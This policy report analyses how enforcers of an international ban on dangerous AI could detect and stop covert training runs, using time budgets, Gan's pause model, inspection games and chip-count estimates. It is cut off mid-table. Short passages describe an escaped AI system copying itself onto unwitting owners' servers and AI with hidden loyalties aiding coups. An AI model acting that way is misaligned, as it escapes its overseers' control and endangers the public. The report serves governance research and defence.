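# Checks on AI enforcers and the speed needed to stop a rogue AI project

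## Why enforcers need checks, and how checks use up time

An international ban on dangerous AI development would need an enforcement regime, meaning the rules, inspectors and powers that states or an agency would use to stop the forbidden work. An enforcer within that regime must be able to order or carry out a shutdown, a seizure, a sanction or even a military strike. Because an enforcer may make mistakes or abuse these powers, the usual checks are a court, a vote of several states, or a duty to disclose the evidence. Each takes time, and a hidden project may succeed while the enforcer waits.

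Suppose a furniture importer's warehouse draws far more electricity than the business needs, and a former technician tells inspectors that it holds a few thousand undeclared AI chips. The inspectors have the authority to cut its power today. They could also present their evidence to a court, or to a council of the states that signed the ban, and wait for permission. If the technician is lying out of spite and the building houses a payroll company's servers, cutting the power today would wreck a lawful business. But waiting for a hearing would let the people inside keep training their model if he is telling the truth.

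### What a ban would cover, and why chips matter

Proposals differ in how much they forbid. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises one of them, Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause frontier development in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centres.

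Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to stop much earlier, and possibly for decades, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They use "superintelligence" to mean, roughly, AI that is far better than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Their draft measures the size of training runs, which set a model's internal parameters, in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The agreement would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so developers had already exceeded the proposed ceiling by 2025.

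Developers reach such totals by wiring together thousands of specialised chips, which gives inspectors something physical to look for. Nvidia designs the vast majority of these chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and a single company, ASML, builds the most advanced lithography machines used to make them. Scher and colleagues measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, or 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Their draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Chips with that capacity cost about $500,000 in 2025.

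Sixteen H100s, running at half their peak speed in a faster 8-bit format, would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. On the same assumptions, a warehouse with 1,000 of the chips would pass the 10^24 ceiling in about 12 days, and one with 10,000 in little more than a day. Larger sites are easier to find, however. Scher and colleagues think that finding 100,000 chips in one place is easy and finding 10,000 is probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect fewer than 100 to be hard to find. These are judgements, not test results, but they suggest that the difficult cases are clusters small enough to hide but large enough to break the ceiling within weeks.

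Exceeding the ceiling breaks the rules but is not yet a catastrophe, because Scher and colleagues set the ceiling below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, given the algorithms of 2025. That margin shrinks as algorithms improve. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year, so Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research as well as large training runs.

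### A hidden run, an open breakout and an escaped system

Breakout means breaking an agreement's limits, openly or secretly, to reach a dangerous capability before others can stop it. Breakout time runs from the start of the violation to the point where stopping it no longer helps. How much of that time an enforcer can use depends heavily on the kind of threat.

With a covert training run, such as the one in the warehouse, most of the breakout time may have passed before the first inspector hears of it. Inspectors then spend some of the remaining time finding out whether the suspicion is true. But once the project is exposed, a few engineers and a police unit can stop it, at least where the host government cooperates.

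In an open breakout, a state that already holds chips expels the inspectors, or announces that it is leaving the agreement, and starts training in its data centres. There is little to detect or confirm, but the hardware is ready and the state can defend it, so breakout time may be short and a shutdown slow or violent. Scher and colleagues take this objection to their own plan seriously. They write that if governments decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They still leave the chips in place, because decommissioning them would deprive people of safe AI systems, and they rely on verification and political will to make up for the shorter breakout time.

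The third threat is an AI system that has escaped its developer, with copies running on computers the developer does not control. The time available to enforcers depends on how quickly the system can copy itself or do serious harm. A limit on training does not slow it down, because the dangerous capability already exists. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training one, so the copies may sit on ordinary servers whose owners don't know about them. Cutting the power at one warehouse might achieve very little, and cutting it everywhere would hurt many bystanders. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model can do catastrophic harm merely by running, governments must control its use as well as its training, with more invasive measures. Their draft is meant to stop development before that point.

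### The time budget

Back in the warehouse, four things have to happen before the model is finished. Someone must notice the electricity use or hear from the technician; the time from the start of the violation to this first credible sign is the detection delay. Inspectors must then turn the sign into evidence good enough to act on, which is the confirmation delay. Whoever has the authority must approve the action. This decision delay includes any court hearing, vote or disclosure that the rules require beforehand. Finally, people must actually stop the machines, and the time from order to halt is the execution delay. Enforcement works only if

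detection + confirmation + decision + execution < breakout time.

Rearranged, the condition gives the time left for checks:

time for checks = breakout time − detection − confirmation − execution.

Similarly, Gan's model of a pause between two countries subtracts the time a response takes from the time a rival needs to catch up. The result is his response window, the time within which a violation must be discovered for the response to still succeed.

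In an illustrative case, breakout time is 180 days, the first sign arrives on day 90, confirmation takes 30 days and the shutdown takes 10. That leaves 50 days for a court or council to act. If better algorithms shorten breakout time by a fifth, to 144 days, and the other delays stay the same, the time for checks falls from 50 days to 14, a loss of nearly three quarters. If breakout time stays at 180 days but the first sign arrives on day 150, the shutdown finishes 10 days too late even with no checks at all.

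The time for checks is whatever the other steps leave over, so small changes in those steps can use it up. Detecting a project a week earlier therefore helps just as much as getting a judge to rule a week sooner. People who worry about slow courts might do better to work on finding the warehouses where a rogue project could be hidden.

In practice, the enforcer does not know most of these numbers. When the technician walks in, the inspectors don't know when the training began. It may have begun last week or five months ago, so a judge who asks for ten more days cannot tell whether ten days remain.

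### What each check prevents, and where it costs time

In judicial review, someone with no stake in the raid examines the evidence and the legal authority for a shutdown. In the warehouse case, this would catch an order based on a grudge or one the treaty didn't allow. The hearing adds to decision delay. Confirmation also takes longer, because inspectors who expect a judge to question them will gather more evidence before they ask for a shutdown. How much longer depends on what they must prove. The MIRI draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to investigate motives. The presumption also removes a defence for a company that crossed a limit by accident.

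Multilateral votes guard against a different abuse, in which one state uses the ban to cripple a competitor. If American officials want to black out a Chinese data centre, or Chinese officials an American one, it seems reasonable that they should have to persuade somebody else first. Governments then need time to meet, share intelligence they would rather keep secret, and bargain. If members hold vetoes, the delay has no upper limit. Votes can also lengthen confirmation, before anyone has proposed a shutdown. Under the MIRI draft, an executive council, at first just the United States and China, must approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of sites that one party suspects.

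Transparency duties require the enforcer to show its evidence and reasons to the accused, to other governments or to the public. An official who must publish them finds it harder to invent a violation or hide a commercial motive. But the enforcer needs time to work out what it can release without exposing a source. Disclosure before the raid also warns the suspects, who may move the chips, or drop their precautions and rush the run. If they rush, the check shortens breakout time as well as using it up.

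A check can be prior approval, which the enforcer must get before it acts, or review after the fact, which comes soon after the action and carries the power to reverse it. If the inspectors cut the warehouse's power tonight and face a judge on Thursday, the hearing uses none of the time budget. That may work for a power cut, but a judge cannot reverse a missile strike or restore chips that soldiers have destroyed. And review after the fact protects people only if the enforcer obeys rulings against it.

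### The case for restraining the enforcer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom comes closer than most to supplying an argument for letting the enforcer act alone when time is so short. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) suggests that technology may at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless societies acquire far stronger powers of preventive policing and global governance than they have now. Bostrom is concerned with technology in general, and AI is one possible case. He writes that whether policing could work depends on how long the destructive technology takes to deploy, how observable the preparations are, and whether anyone can tell them from innocent behaviour. These factors correspond to breakout time, detection and confirmation.

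Bostrom calls his version of intensive policing a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious activity, and an officer watching the feed can send a drone or a police unit. Other people and software monitor the officers to prevent abuse, but this check happens while the officers act, and no judge approves the drone beforehand. At the level of states, he suggests that a global institution might even keep its own nuclear arsenal as a buffer against breakout attempts.

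Bostrom acknowledges that better social control could protect despots from rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could use surveillance to impose its views on everyone else. He also warns that a world government would be a single point of failure, because political progress might end if a bad ideology or a special interest captured it. He mostly sets these objections aside as already well known, and doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. The paper therefore argues for strong enforcement powers, but not for unchecked ones.

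Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes mechanisms that bear on how an enforcer might turn such powers to its own ends, although the report is about seizures of power in general and not treaty inspectors. Even dictators today need soldiers and officials who will obey them. Advanced AI could replace those people with systems that are loyal to one leader or have hidden loyalties, and it could give a few insiders sole access to powerful abilities such as hacking. An inspectorate with no advanced AI of its own would have few of these opportunities. But *AI-Enabled Coups* also describes how a leading AI project might extend its lead by lobbying for restrictions on competitors or by sabotaging them. A legal power to shut down other people's data centres would serve both purposes.

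Forethought also expects scrutiny to weaken in a crisis, when a head of state can deploy AI under emergency powers with minimal oversight. The discovery of a covert training run would be such a crisis, and so would a false report of one. The remedies in Forethought's report resemble the checks above. For any centralised AI project, it wants oversight by legislative committees and courts, and ideally by allied nations. For military AI, it considers requiring several senior officials to approve orders, possibly with judicial vetoes. It also wants information about capabilities shared with legislators from all major parties. These measures suit a danger that builds up over months of development and procurement, but an enforcer facing a live training run has less time for them.

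In response to the charge of authoritarianism, Scher and colleagues admit that the powers to centralise AI infrastructure, monitor training and track researchers are open to abuse by officials. Their main reply is a comparison with the alternative. Without an agreement, they expect a private company, perhaps with government partners, to build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. They add that the United States government already conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts nuclear publications. They suggest multilateral controls, narrow authority and transparency for the new powers.

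The comparison is persuasive if one shares their forecast, but even then it shows only that some ban is better than none. A government that accepts it must still decide how many checks to include, and their reply lists safeguards without estimating how long any of them would take. This gap matters because they concede a few paragraphs later that a breakout might leave others "little time" to respond, and multilateral control would have to work within that time.

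Their answer also works best while nobody may build dangerous AI. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that many versions of such restraint tend to concentrate power, especially those that leave room for safety research and for approving further progress. The MIRI plan has a version of this problem in its final stage, since it lists a globally monitored AI project among the possible conditions for lifting the ban. Whoever runs that project while others remain under the ban will hold something close to the exclusive access that worries Forethought.

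### Acting wrongly and acting too late

An enforcer can act wrongly, either by responding to a false alarm or by using its powers for its own purposes. It can also act too late, after breakout time has run out. Checks reduce the risk of wrongful action, but checks that must be completed before the enforcer acts increase the risk that it will act too late.

Bostrom thinks that if nuclear explosions had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Anyone who accepts that ratio treats a missed plotter as at least a hundred times worse than a wrongful imprisonment, and will act on suspicions that have about a 1 per cent chance of being right. If the threat is human extinction, the acceptable chance falls much further, until almost any rumour about a warehouse justifies a raid. This reasoning makes some sense, but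 it is dangerous when enforcers apply it themselves, because they also estimate how likely the rumour is to be true, and an official who wants a rival's data centre closed need only claim a small probability.

Bad enforcement may also do considerable harm. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers the interests of people now alive, Bostrom (2026) warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. A mistaken power cut might disrupt a payroll company for a week, but a captured enforcement agency could do much more damage, and Forethought fears that people who seize power with AI might hold it indefinitely. Errors in either direction can therefore be permanent, so neither speed nor caution should always take priority. If the time available is fixed, a stricter prior check means fewer wrongful shutdowns but more late ones. Inspectors who find the warehouse a month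 sooner can reduce both, because the judge has time to read the evidence and the engineers still arrive before the training ends.

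## Formal models of how long a response may take

How long a judge or a council may take depends on how fast a hidden project is moving. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works this out for two countries that have agreed to pause AI development but might cheat. In his model, the time available to respond shrinks each month, even while both countries comply.

### Leader, follower and catch-up time

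In Gan's model, one country leads and another follows six months behind. The leader starts with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, and the follower is just short of that point. The capability scale ends at an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower advances partly through its own research, at a pace that depends on its chips and on how good its models already are. It also advances by picking up knowledge from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month. It supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start, when there is a lot to copy, and falls to zero as the follower catches up.

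Suppose the leader stops and the follower doesn't. In a simplified version of the model, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, *a*, while diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap is left. If the gap is *G* when the leader stops, the follower catches up after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. The fraction δG/a compares diffusion with the follower's own research at that moment. When it is about 3.9, T comes out at twice the leader's head start, because the follower has less and less to copy on the last stretch. A follower six months behind then needs 12 months. Gan did not measure either figure. He took both from the AI Futures Project and chose a diffusion rate and a research speed that reproduce them.

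If both countries pause, their AI capabilities freeze, but they keep adding chips. In the model, their computing capacity doubles every six months. Quadrupling computing capacity only doubles the speed of research, so research speed doubles once a year. A follower that cheats later in the pause therefore starts with the same AI models but more chips, and catches up faster. It needs 12 months if it starts cheating when the pause begins, 8.61 months if it starts at month 12, and 5.74 months if it starts at month 24. Comparing only the two countries' best AI models would show no change. If the pause also froze the stock of chips, catch-up time in the model would stop falling.

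The response has to fit inside that time. If D is the detection delay and ℓ is the time that the response takes after the alarm, the leader keeps its lead only if

D + ℓ < catch-up time on the date when the cheating starts.

The leader is also safe if the agreed pause ends before the follower can catch up, because the leader then restarts anyway. ℓ should include the delays in confirming a violation, deciding on a response and carrying it out. Suppose an inspectorate needs ten months to detect a covert training run. If the cheating starts on the first day of the pause, the leader has two months left to respond. If it starts at month 12, the inspectorate detects it about six weeks after the follower has caught up.

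### What deters a cheat, and what monitoring may cost

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive. He values an agreement that both sides keep at 2.5 for each country, and an open race at 1.0 for each. If one country breaks out and the other never responds, the cheat gets 3.2 and the country left waiting gets 0.6. If monitoring reveals the cheating in time, the honest country restarts its own programme and both return to the race. Compared with keeping the agreement, a cheat therefore gains 0.7 if the breakout works and loses 1.5 if it fails. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32 per cent.

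Let *m* be the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce while someone is cheating. The chance of a finding within a response window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw). Setting this at 32 per cent gives a lower bound on monitoring:

m ≥ 0.383/w.

The upper bound comes from the cost of monitoring, which is 27*m* for each country in the example. Neither country will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains by avoiding the race, so *m* cannot exceed 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings per month. The two bounds meet at a response window of 6.89 months, the "critical window". If the window is longer, some level of monitoring deters cheating and is worth its cost. If it is shorter, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth, and at least one country would rather race.

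With an instant response, the window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause, and voluntary cooperation is no longer supported. This happens at month 14.8 if the response takes one month, and at month 10.9 if it takes two. Each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months, because chip-building reduces catch-up time by only about a week per month, while a council that deliberates for a month uses up a full month of the window.

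Deliberation shortens cooperation considerably, but cheaper monitoring can make up for this. At half the monitoring cost, cooperation lasts until month 31.8 with an instant response and until month 25.4 with a two-month response. Cooperation therefore lasts longer with a slow council and cheap monitoring than with an instant response and expensive monitoring. At double the cost, the agreement cannot start at all. Gan also finds that a verified promise by the follower to match the leader's safety research would move the baseline date from month 18.9 to month 25.5, because it makes cooperation safer and so more valuable to both.

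### Deterred, but likely to succeed

At the start of the pause, a rate of only 0.0319 findings per month is enough to deter cheating. At that rate, the average wait for a finding is about 31 months, far longer than the 12-month window. A government that weighs its gains and losses as the model assumes will not cheat, but one that cheats anyway will succeed 68 per cent of the time.

This result means that an agreement can hold even when monitoring is quite poor. It is less reassuring for an enforcer, who must also deal with cheaters the model doesn't cover. A government may underrate the monitoring or value victory more than the model assumes, and a company or military faction may cheat without asking its government. Odds of detection that are just high enough to deter the model's government would not deter these cheaters, and about two in three would go undetected.

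Gan gives the formula for a stricter standard. To hold the chance of a successful breakout to β, monitoring must reach

m ≥ ln(1/β)/w.

For β = 5 per cent and a 12-month window, this works out at 0.25 findings per month, or one every four months on average. That is almost eight times the rate needed for deterrence and 4.5 times the highest rate the two countries will pay for. They would accept it only if the price of monitoring fell by more than three quarters. If they spent all they were willing to, a breakout on the first day would still succeed about half the time.

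A slower response makes the 5 per cent standard harder to meet, and the effect grows as the pause goes on. At the start of the pause, taking two months to respond instead of responding instantly raises the required monitoring from 0.25 to 0.30 findings per month, an increase of a fifth. At month 24, the same delay raises it from 0.52 to 0.80, an increase of about half, and leaves a window of only 3.7 months.

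### Rivals that are nearly equal

These numbers make the enforcer's task look too easy, because the follower in the main example depends so heavily on copying. A follower with as many chips as the leader, and no need to copy, would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the countries will pay for at the baseline price. At half that price, the critical window is 3.45 months, and an agreement could at least begin.

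If the two countries have equal capability, a country that cheats takes the lead at once, so there is no catch-up time to measure. Gan instead calculates how large a lead it needs for that lead to be decisive, in months of full-speed progress. The table shows his results for the baseline monitoring cost and an instant response.

| Rivals | Window at the start (months) | Window at month 24 (months) | Cooperation lasts until |
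|---|---|---|---|
| Six months apart, follower copies heavily (main example) | 12.0 | 5.74 | month 18.9 |
| Six months apart, diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress | 7.6 | 2.60 | month 2.5 |
| Six months apart, equal computing, no diffusion | 4.4 | 1.22 | cannot start |
| Equal, a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | 1.71 | cannot start |
| Equal, a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 3.86 | month 12.4 |
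| Equal, an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | 6.52 | month 22.8 |

The paper does not say which row fits the United States and China. But none of the rows gives a long enough period for a five-year pause like the one in Plan A without cheaper monitoring or some other change in the terms.

### Restarting is not shutting down

In this model, the honest country responds to discovered cheating by resuming its own development, which requires no court, no access to the suspect's territory and no help from the suspect's police. An instant response is therefore at least imaginable. But it also restarts the race that the agreement was meant to prevent, and in the example a race carries a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 10 per cent under cooperation. An enforcer who wants to keep dangerous AI from being built has to stop the cheat, which probably takes longer than resuming development.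 The deadline also differs, because the enforcer has to act before the hidden project becomes dangerous, which may happen before or after that project matches the leader's frozen models.

Even the threat to restart may not be credible. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, racing carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, far higher than the example assumes. At that risk, the leader would rather let the follower pull ahead than race, and the follower can work this out. Gan finds that the threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research during the pause, and that cooperation can then be sustained only until month 10.4.

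He also treats being overtaken as a defeat, which his own simulation doesn't fully support. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out a full 36-month pause, the follower overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the top capability level first, at month 39.6. The catch-up deadline therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country can immediately use it against its rival.

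The precise dates deserve little weight. Gan, the paper's only author, used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and takes responsibility for the results. He calls the payoffs illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and strategic control. He counts money and staff as monitoring costs, but leaves out any security a country loses by opening its facilities. The direction of the effects seems more robust. More chips shorten the window, and a slower response ends the agreement sooner.

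The model's most important omission for the question of checks is the possibility of false alarms. It assumes that every finding is true and public, so a court reviewing the evidence could never discover a mistake. The model therefore counts the harm from delay but none of the possible benefits of review.

### What inspection games add

Inspection games are mathematical models in which an inspector with a limited number of visits faces a party that may break the rules at a time of its choosing. The mathematician Melvin Dresher published an early one in 1962 and suggested using it to police a nuclear test ban. According to *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), later authors extended his model to include false alarms, missed violations and how soon a violation is detected.

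Avenhaus and Canty (1996), in *Interim Inspection*, judge an inspection plan by the expected time until it detects a violation, rather than by the probability that it ever does. A plan with a 95 per cent chance of eventually finding the warehouse would score well on probability, but might find it a year after the model was finished.

*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) separates two versions of the problem. In "playing for time", the harm grows every day the violation goes unnoticed. In "critical time", the inspector wins only by finding the violation before a deadline. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, sets such deadlines according to how long a state would need to turn its material into bomb parts. They range from seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium. *A sequential attribute sampling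 inspection game for item facilities* (Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, 2001) applies a critical time to sites that store large numbers of identical items, which is roughly what a chip inspector would face. Catch-up time in Gan's model is also a critical time, but it gets shorter as the agreement ages.

In the simplest playing-for-time game, an inspector will search a facility thoroughly at the end of the year and may make one visit before then. If the operator knows the date of that visit, the inspector's best choice is mid-year, which lets a violation run for up to six months. If the date is secret, the inspector does better by drawing a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and visiting after a fraction 1 − e^(−u) of the year has passed. The operator's best response is also random, with a 37 per cent chance of starting the violation at once. Neither acts after about seven and a half months,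 because the final search is then too close. The expected detection time falls to 1/e of the year, or 4.4 months. With two surprise visits it is about 2.6 months, and with three it is about 1.8 months.

Those 4.4 months happen to equal the whole catch-up time of the follower with equal computing power. With one surprise visit a year, detection would on average use up all the available time, leaving none to confirm the finding or decide on a response. The game also assumes that the inspector already knows which building to visit and is certain to find everything at the end of the year. Neither assumption holds for a project hidden in, for example, a warehouse registered to a furniture importer.

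The older theory uses the same test for deterrence as Gan. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) counts inspections as a deterrent if a violator can expect to do worse by cheating than by complying. Avenhaus and Krieger work through a small example with two periods and enough money to inspect only one. If inspections never err, a cheat runs a 50 per cent risk of being caught, so the penalty must exceed the gain from undetected cheating to deter it.

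False alarms weaken deterrence because they make honesty less attractive. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2011) derives the penalty needed to deter cheating when an inspector makes two surprise visits a year. If the visits never miss a violation and never raise a false alarm, the penalty must outweigh the gain from four months of undetected cheating. If the average harm to an honest operator from false accusations at each visit equals the gain from one month of cheating, the penalty must outweigh the gain from five months. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter by Avenhaus and Canty, points out that inspectors and operators therefore both want fewer false alarms.

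Even so, the 2011 paper concludes that false alarms barely shift the best dates for inspections, and that "for planning purposes they may be ignored". That conclusion depends on the model's assumptions that a false alarm causes a fixed loss, that inspectors always clear it up, and that the game then goes on. *Playing for time* (2005) also makes the loss from a false alarm independent of time. These assumptions are reasonable in a reactor hall, where inspectors can measure the same material again. But checking the technician's story about the warehouse may take weeks, and if he is right, the training continues in the meantime.

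### How long to review an alarm

The following worked example is original to this reference and uses illustrative numbers to value both the benefits and harms of delay. Inspectors have the technician's report and must choose a review length of *r* weeks. They shut the warehouse down at the end of the review unless it has cleared the suspects.

- *p* is the chance that the report is true.
- τ is the average time that a review needs to expose a false report. A false report survives *r* weeks of review with probability e^(−r/τ).
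- *h* is the hazard, the chance per week that a real project succeeds.
- *L* is the loss if a real project succeeds, and *W* is the loss from shutting down an innocent site.

A review never clears a real project in this example, and a shutdown always works if it comes in time. The expected loss is then

(1 − p) × W × e^(−r/τ) + p × L × (1 − e^(−hr)).

The first term is the cost of wrongful shutdowns, which falls as the review goes on, and the second is the cost of late ones, which rises. The best moment to stop is when another day of review would add as much to the second as it takes off the first. As long as *h* is small, that happens at about

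r = τ × ln[ (1 − p)W / (p × L × h × τ) ],

or at zero if the logarithm is negative. The table gives the best review in weeks when the report is as likely to be true as false and a review exposes false reports in one week on average.

| Hazard per week | L/W = 1 | L/W = 10 | L/W = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (about 5% a year) | 6.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 (about 41% a year) | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 0.1 (about 99% a year) | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |

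Because of the logarithm, a tenfold error in the hazard or in the stakes changes the answer by only 2.3 weeks. This helps because nobody will know either number well. Estimates of a covert project's chances, such as those made for Plan A, could provide a value for *h*.

A review can last too long, though. With a hazard of 0.01 and L/W = 10, acting at once has an expected loss of 0.50W. A review of 2.3 weeks cuts this to 0.16W, but a review of 12 weeks raises it to 0.57W. If a review would take more than about ten and a half weeks, the inspectors would do better to act at once.

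The best length of review also depends on how likely the report is to be true. In the same case, a report with a 10 per cent chance of being true justifies 4.5 weeks of review, and one with a 90 per cent chance justifies less than a day. A slower reviewer should get somewhat more time, up to a point. If exposing a false report takes four weeks on average instead of one, the best review lasts about 3.7 weeks. If it takes ten weeks, there should be no review, because the evidence comes in too slowly to justify the risk of waiting.

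The constant hazard suits inspectors who do not know when the training began. If they knew the model would be finished on the first of March, they could review the evidence at no risk until shortly before then. The hazard would also rise if the suspects learned of the review and sped up the training.

A reversible action lowers *W*. Cutting the power to a payroll company for a few days does much less damage than destroying its servers. If a mistake does a tenth of the damage, L/W rises from 10 to 100, and the best review time at a hazard of 0.01 falls from 2.3 weeks to zero, so the inspectors should cut the power tonight. Once the machines are off, the hazard at that site falls close to zero, provided nobody has moved the work elsewhere. A judge can then take much longer to decide whether to destroy the chips, because waiting mainly costs the owner lost business.

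If *L* is human extinction and *W* is a bad week for a payroll company, the formula is no longer useful. If *L/W* is a million, then even at the lowest hazard in the table, a review is worthwhile only if the report has less than about a 0.1 per cent chance of being true. Almost any rumour would again justify a raid. This happens because *L* has been raised without reassessing *W*. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war. If a wrongful strike has even a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster as bad as the one it is meant to prevent, *W* is at least a hundredth of *L*. *L/W* then cannot exceed 100, and at the lowest hazard a review of 2.3 weeks or more is worthwhile again. Cutting the power to a warehouse carries no comparable risk in most places, so extinction-level stakes still favour doing that at once.

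## Estimates of how fast a forbidden project could succeed

The worked example used an invented number for the hazard. To estimate the real hazard, the inspectors outside the warehouse would need to know how good the project's algorithms are, how advanced AI was when the ban began, and how many chips the project has, which is the easiest of the three to find out.

### From chips to days

The length of a training run follows from a simple division:

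training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice, which is well below 100 per cent because chips often wait for data. The times in the table are based on a peak of 990 trillion operations per second for each H100 and 40 per cent utilisation. They are 2.5 times as long as the earlier estimates, which were based on the faster 8-bit format and 50 per cent utilisation.

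| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years | 50,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 800 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 292 days | 80 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 6 days | 1.6 years |
| 1,500,000 | 28 minutes | 2 days | 6 months |

With 3,000 chips, the furniture importer's tenants would pass the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about ten days. Detecting the run and getting a court ruling would probably take longer than that, so inspectors will usually arrive after the project has broken the limit. That is tolerable if the dangerous capability needs far more training. The same chips would take 2.7 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

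Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so the last two columns show possible answers, not estimates. If 10^26 FLOP is enough, the enforcer has most of a year to stop a project with 10,000 chips and a month to stop one with 100,000. If it takes 10^28 FLOP, even the larger project needs eight years.

The division also leaves out the many experiments developers run before a final training run and the time lost when large clusters break down, so a real project would take longer than the table suggests. But if a project starts from a stolen or openly published model, some of the training is already done.

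### Better algorithms, and why a cheat might wait

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the rate mentioned earlier. A project with 10,000 chips would need 292 days to train the model if it started now, 97 days if it started in a year, and 32 days if it started in two. After a little over four years, training the model would take less than the 10^24 FLOP ceiling, and anyone with approval for a supposedly harmless run could train it in three days on the same chips.

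The same trend has probably already made the ceiling less effective at the lower end. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted FLOP. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer could match it within the limit about 15 months later. Scher and colleagues expect this, and warn that models trained at the ceiling may be much more capable by the time an agreement takes effect.

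Improving algorithms also change the best strategy for a cheat with a fixed number of chips. A run that would take *T* years today takes *T*/*g*^*t* years if the cheat waits *t* years to start, where *g* is the yearly gain in efficiency. The finishing date is

t + T/g^t,

and it comes earliest when the run itself lasts 1/ln(*g*) years. For *g* = 3 that is about 11 months. A cheat who faces a longer run than this does better to wait, assuming that he can't swap in the new algorithms halfway through.

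A project with 1,000 chips and a target of 10^26 FLOP would need eight years of training if it started today. If it waited two years, it could train for 11 months and finish 2.9 years from now. During the wait, the chips could stay in their crates, drawing no power. An inspector who measured breakout time from the day the chips disappeared would greatly overestimate how long he had, since watching for electricity use would give him only 11 months to find the building.

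If limits on research slowed algorithmic gains from a factor of three to a factor of 1.5 a year, the same project would need at least 5.4 years and would have to run its machines for the last two and a half. The ceiling's hundredfold margin would last 11 years instead of four. These calculations assume that progress is steady and that the project gets new algorithms as soon as everyone else does.

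### Half a million hidden chips

Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (released in July 2026), contains a detailed estimate of what a covert project could do. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the deal.

A supplement to the scenario estimates how many chips China could hide if it began a year before the deal and the United States enforced the rules competently. According to a passage that a reader quotes under *Additional research for Plan A*, China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity (with 80 per cent confidence) before the United States had unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which does not account for the chance that someone later finds the chips.

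The scenario's branch about a covert Chinese project is more modest. It gives the project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses about half of them for AI research. One reader worked out from the branch that the project would reach AI better than top human experts in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. The pause begins in early 2030, roughly a year before an open race would have produced superintelligence, so he was baffled that the remaining work would take more than ten years in secret, especially if the plan requires companies to publish their algorithms.

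The scenario's defenders replied that progress depends heavily on computing capacity and that the hidden project has very little. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* reports an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much computing capacity makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. (An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.) If the same ratio holds for reductions in capacity, a rough calculation shows that a project needing 14 years to do one year of an open project's work has about 1/44 as many chips. For 500,000 hidden chips, that implies a leading open project with about 22 million, or a little over a fifth of the world's research chips. This isn't an unreasonable size, so the long delay at least follows from the group's own assumptions.

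However, the delay depends heavily on the number of chips. The next table applies the same rule to other amounts of hidden hardware. The calculation is rough and was made for this report, not taken from the AI Futures Project's model.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million | Years to do one year of open work |
|---|---|---|
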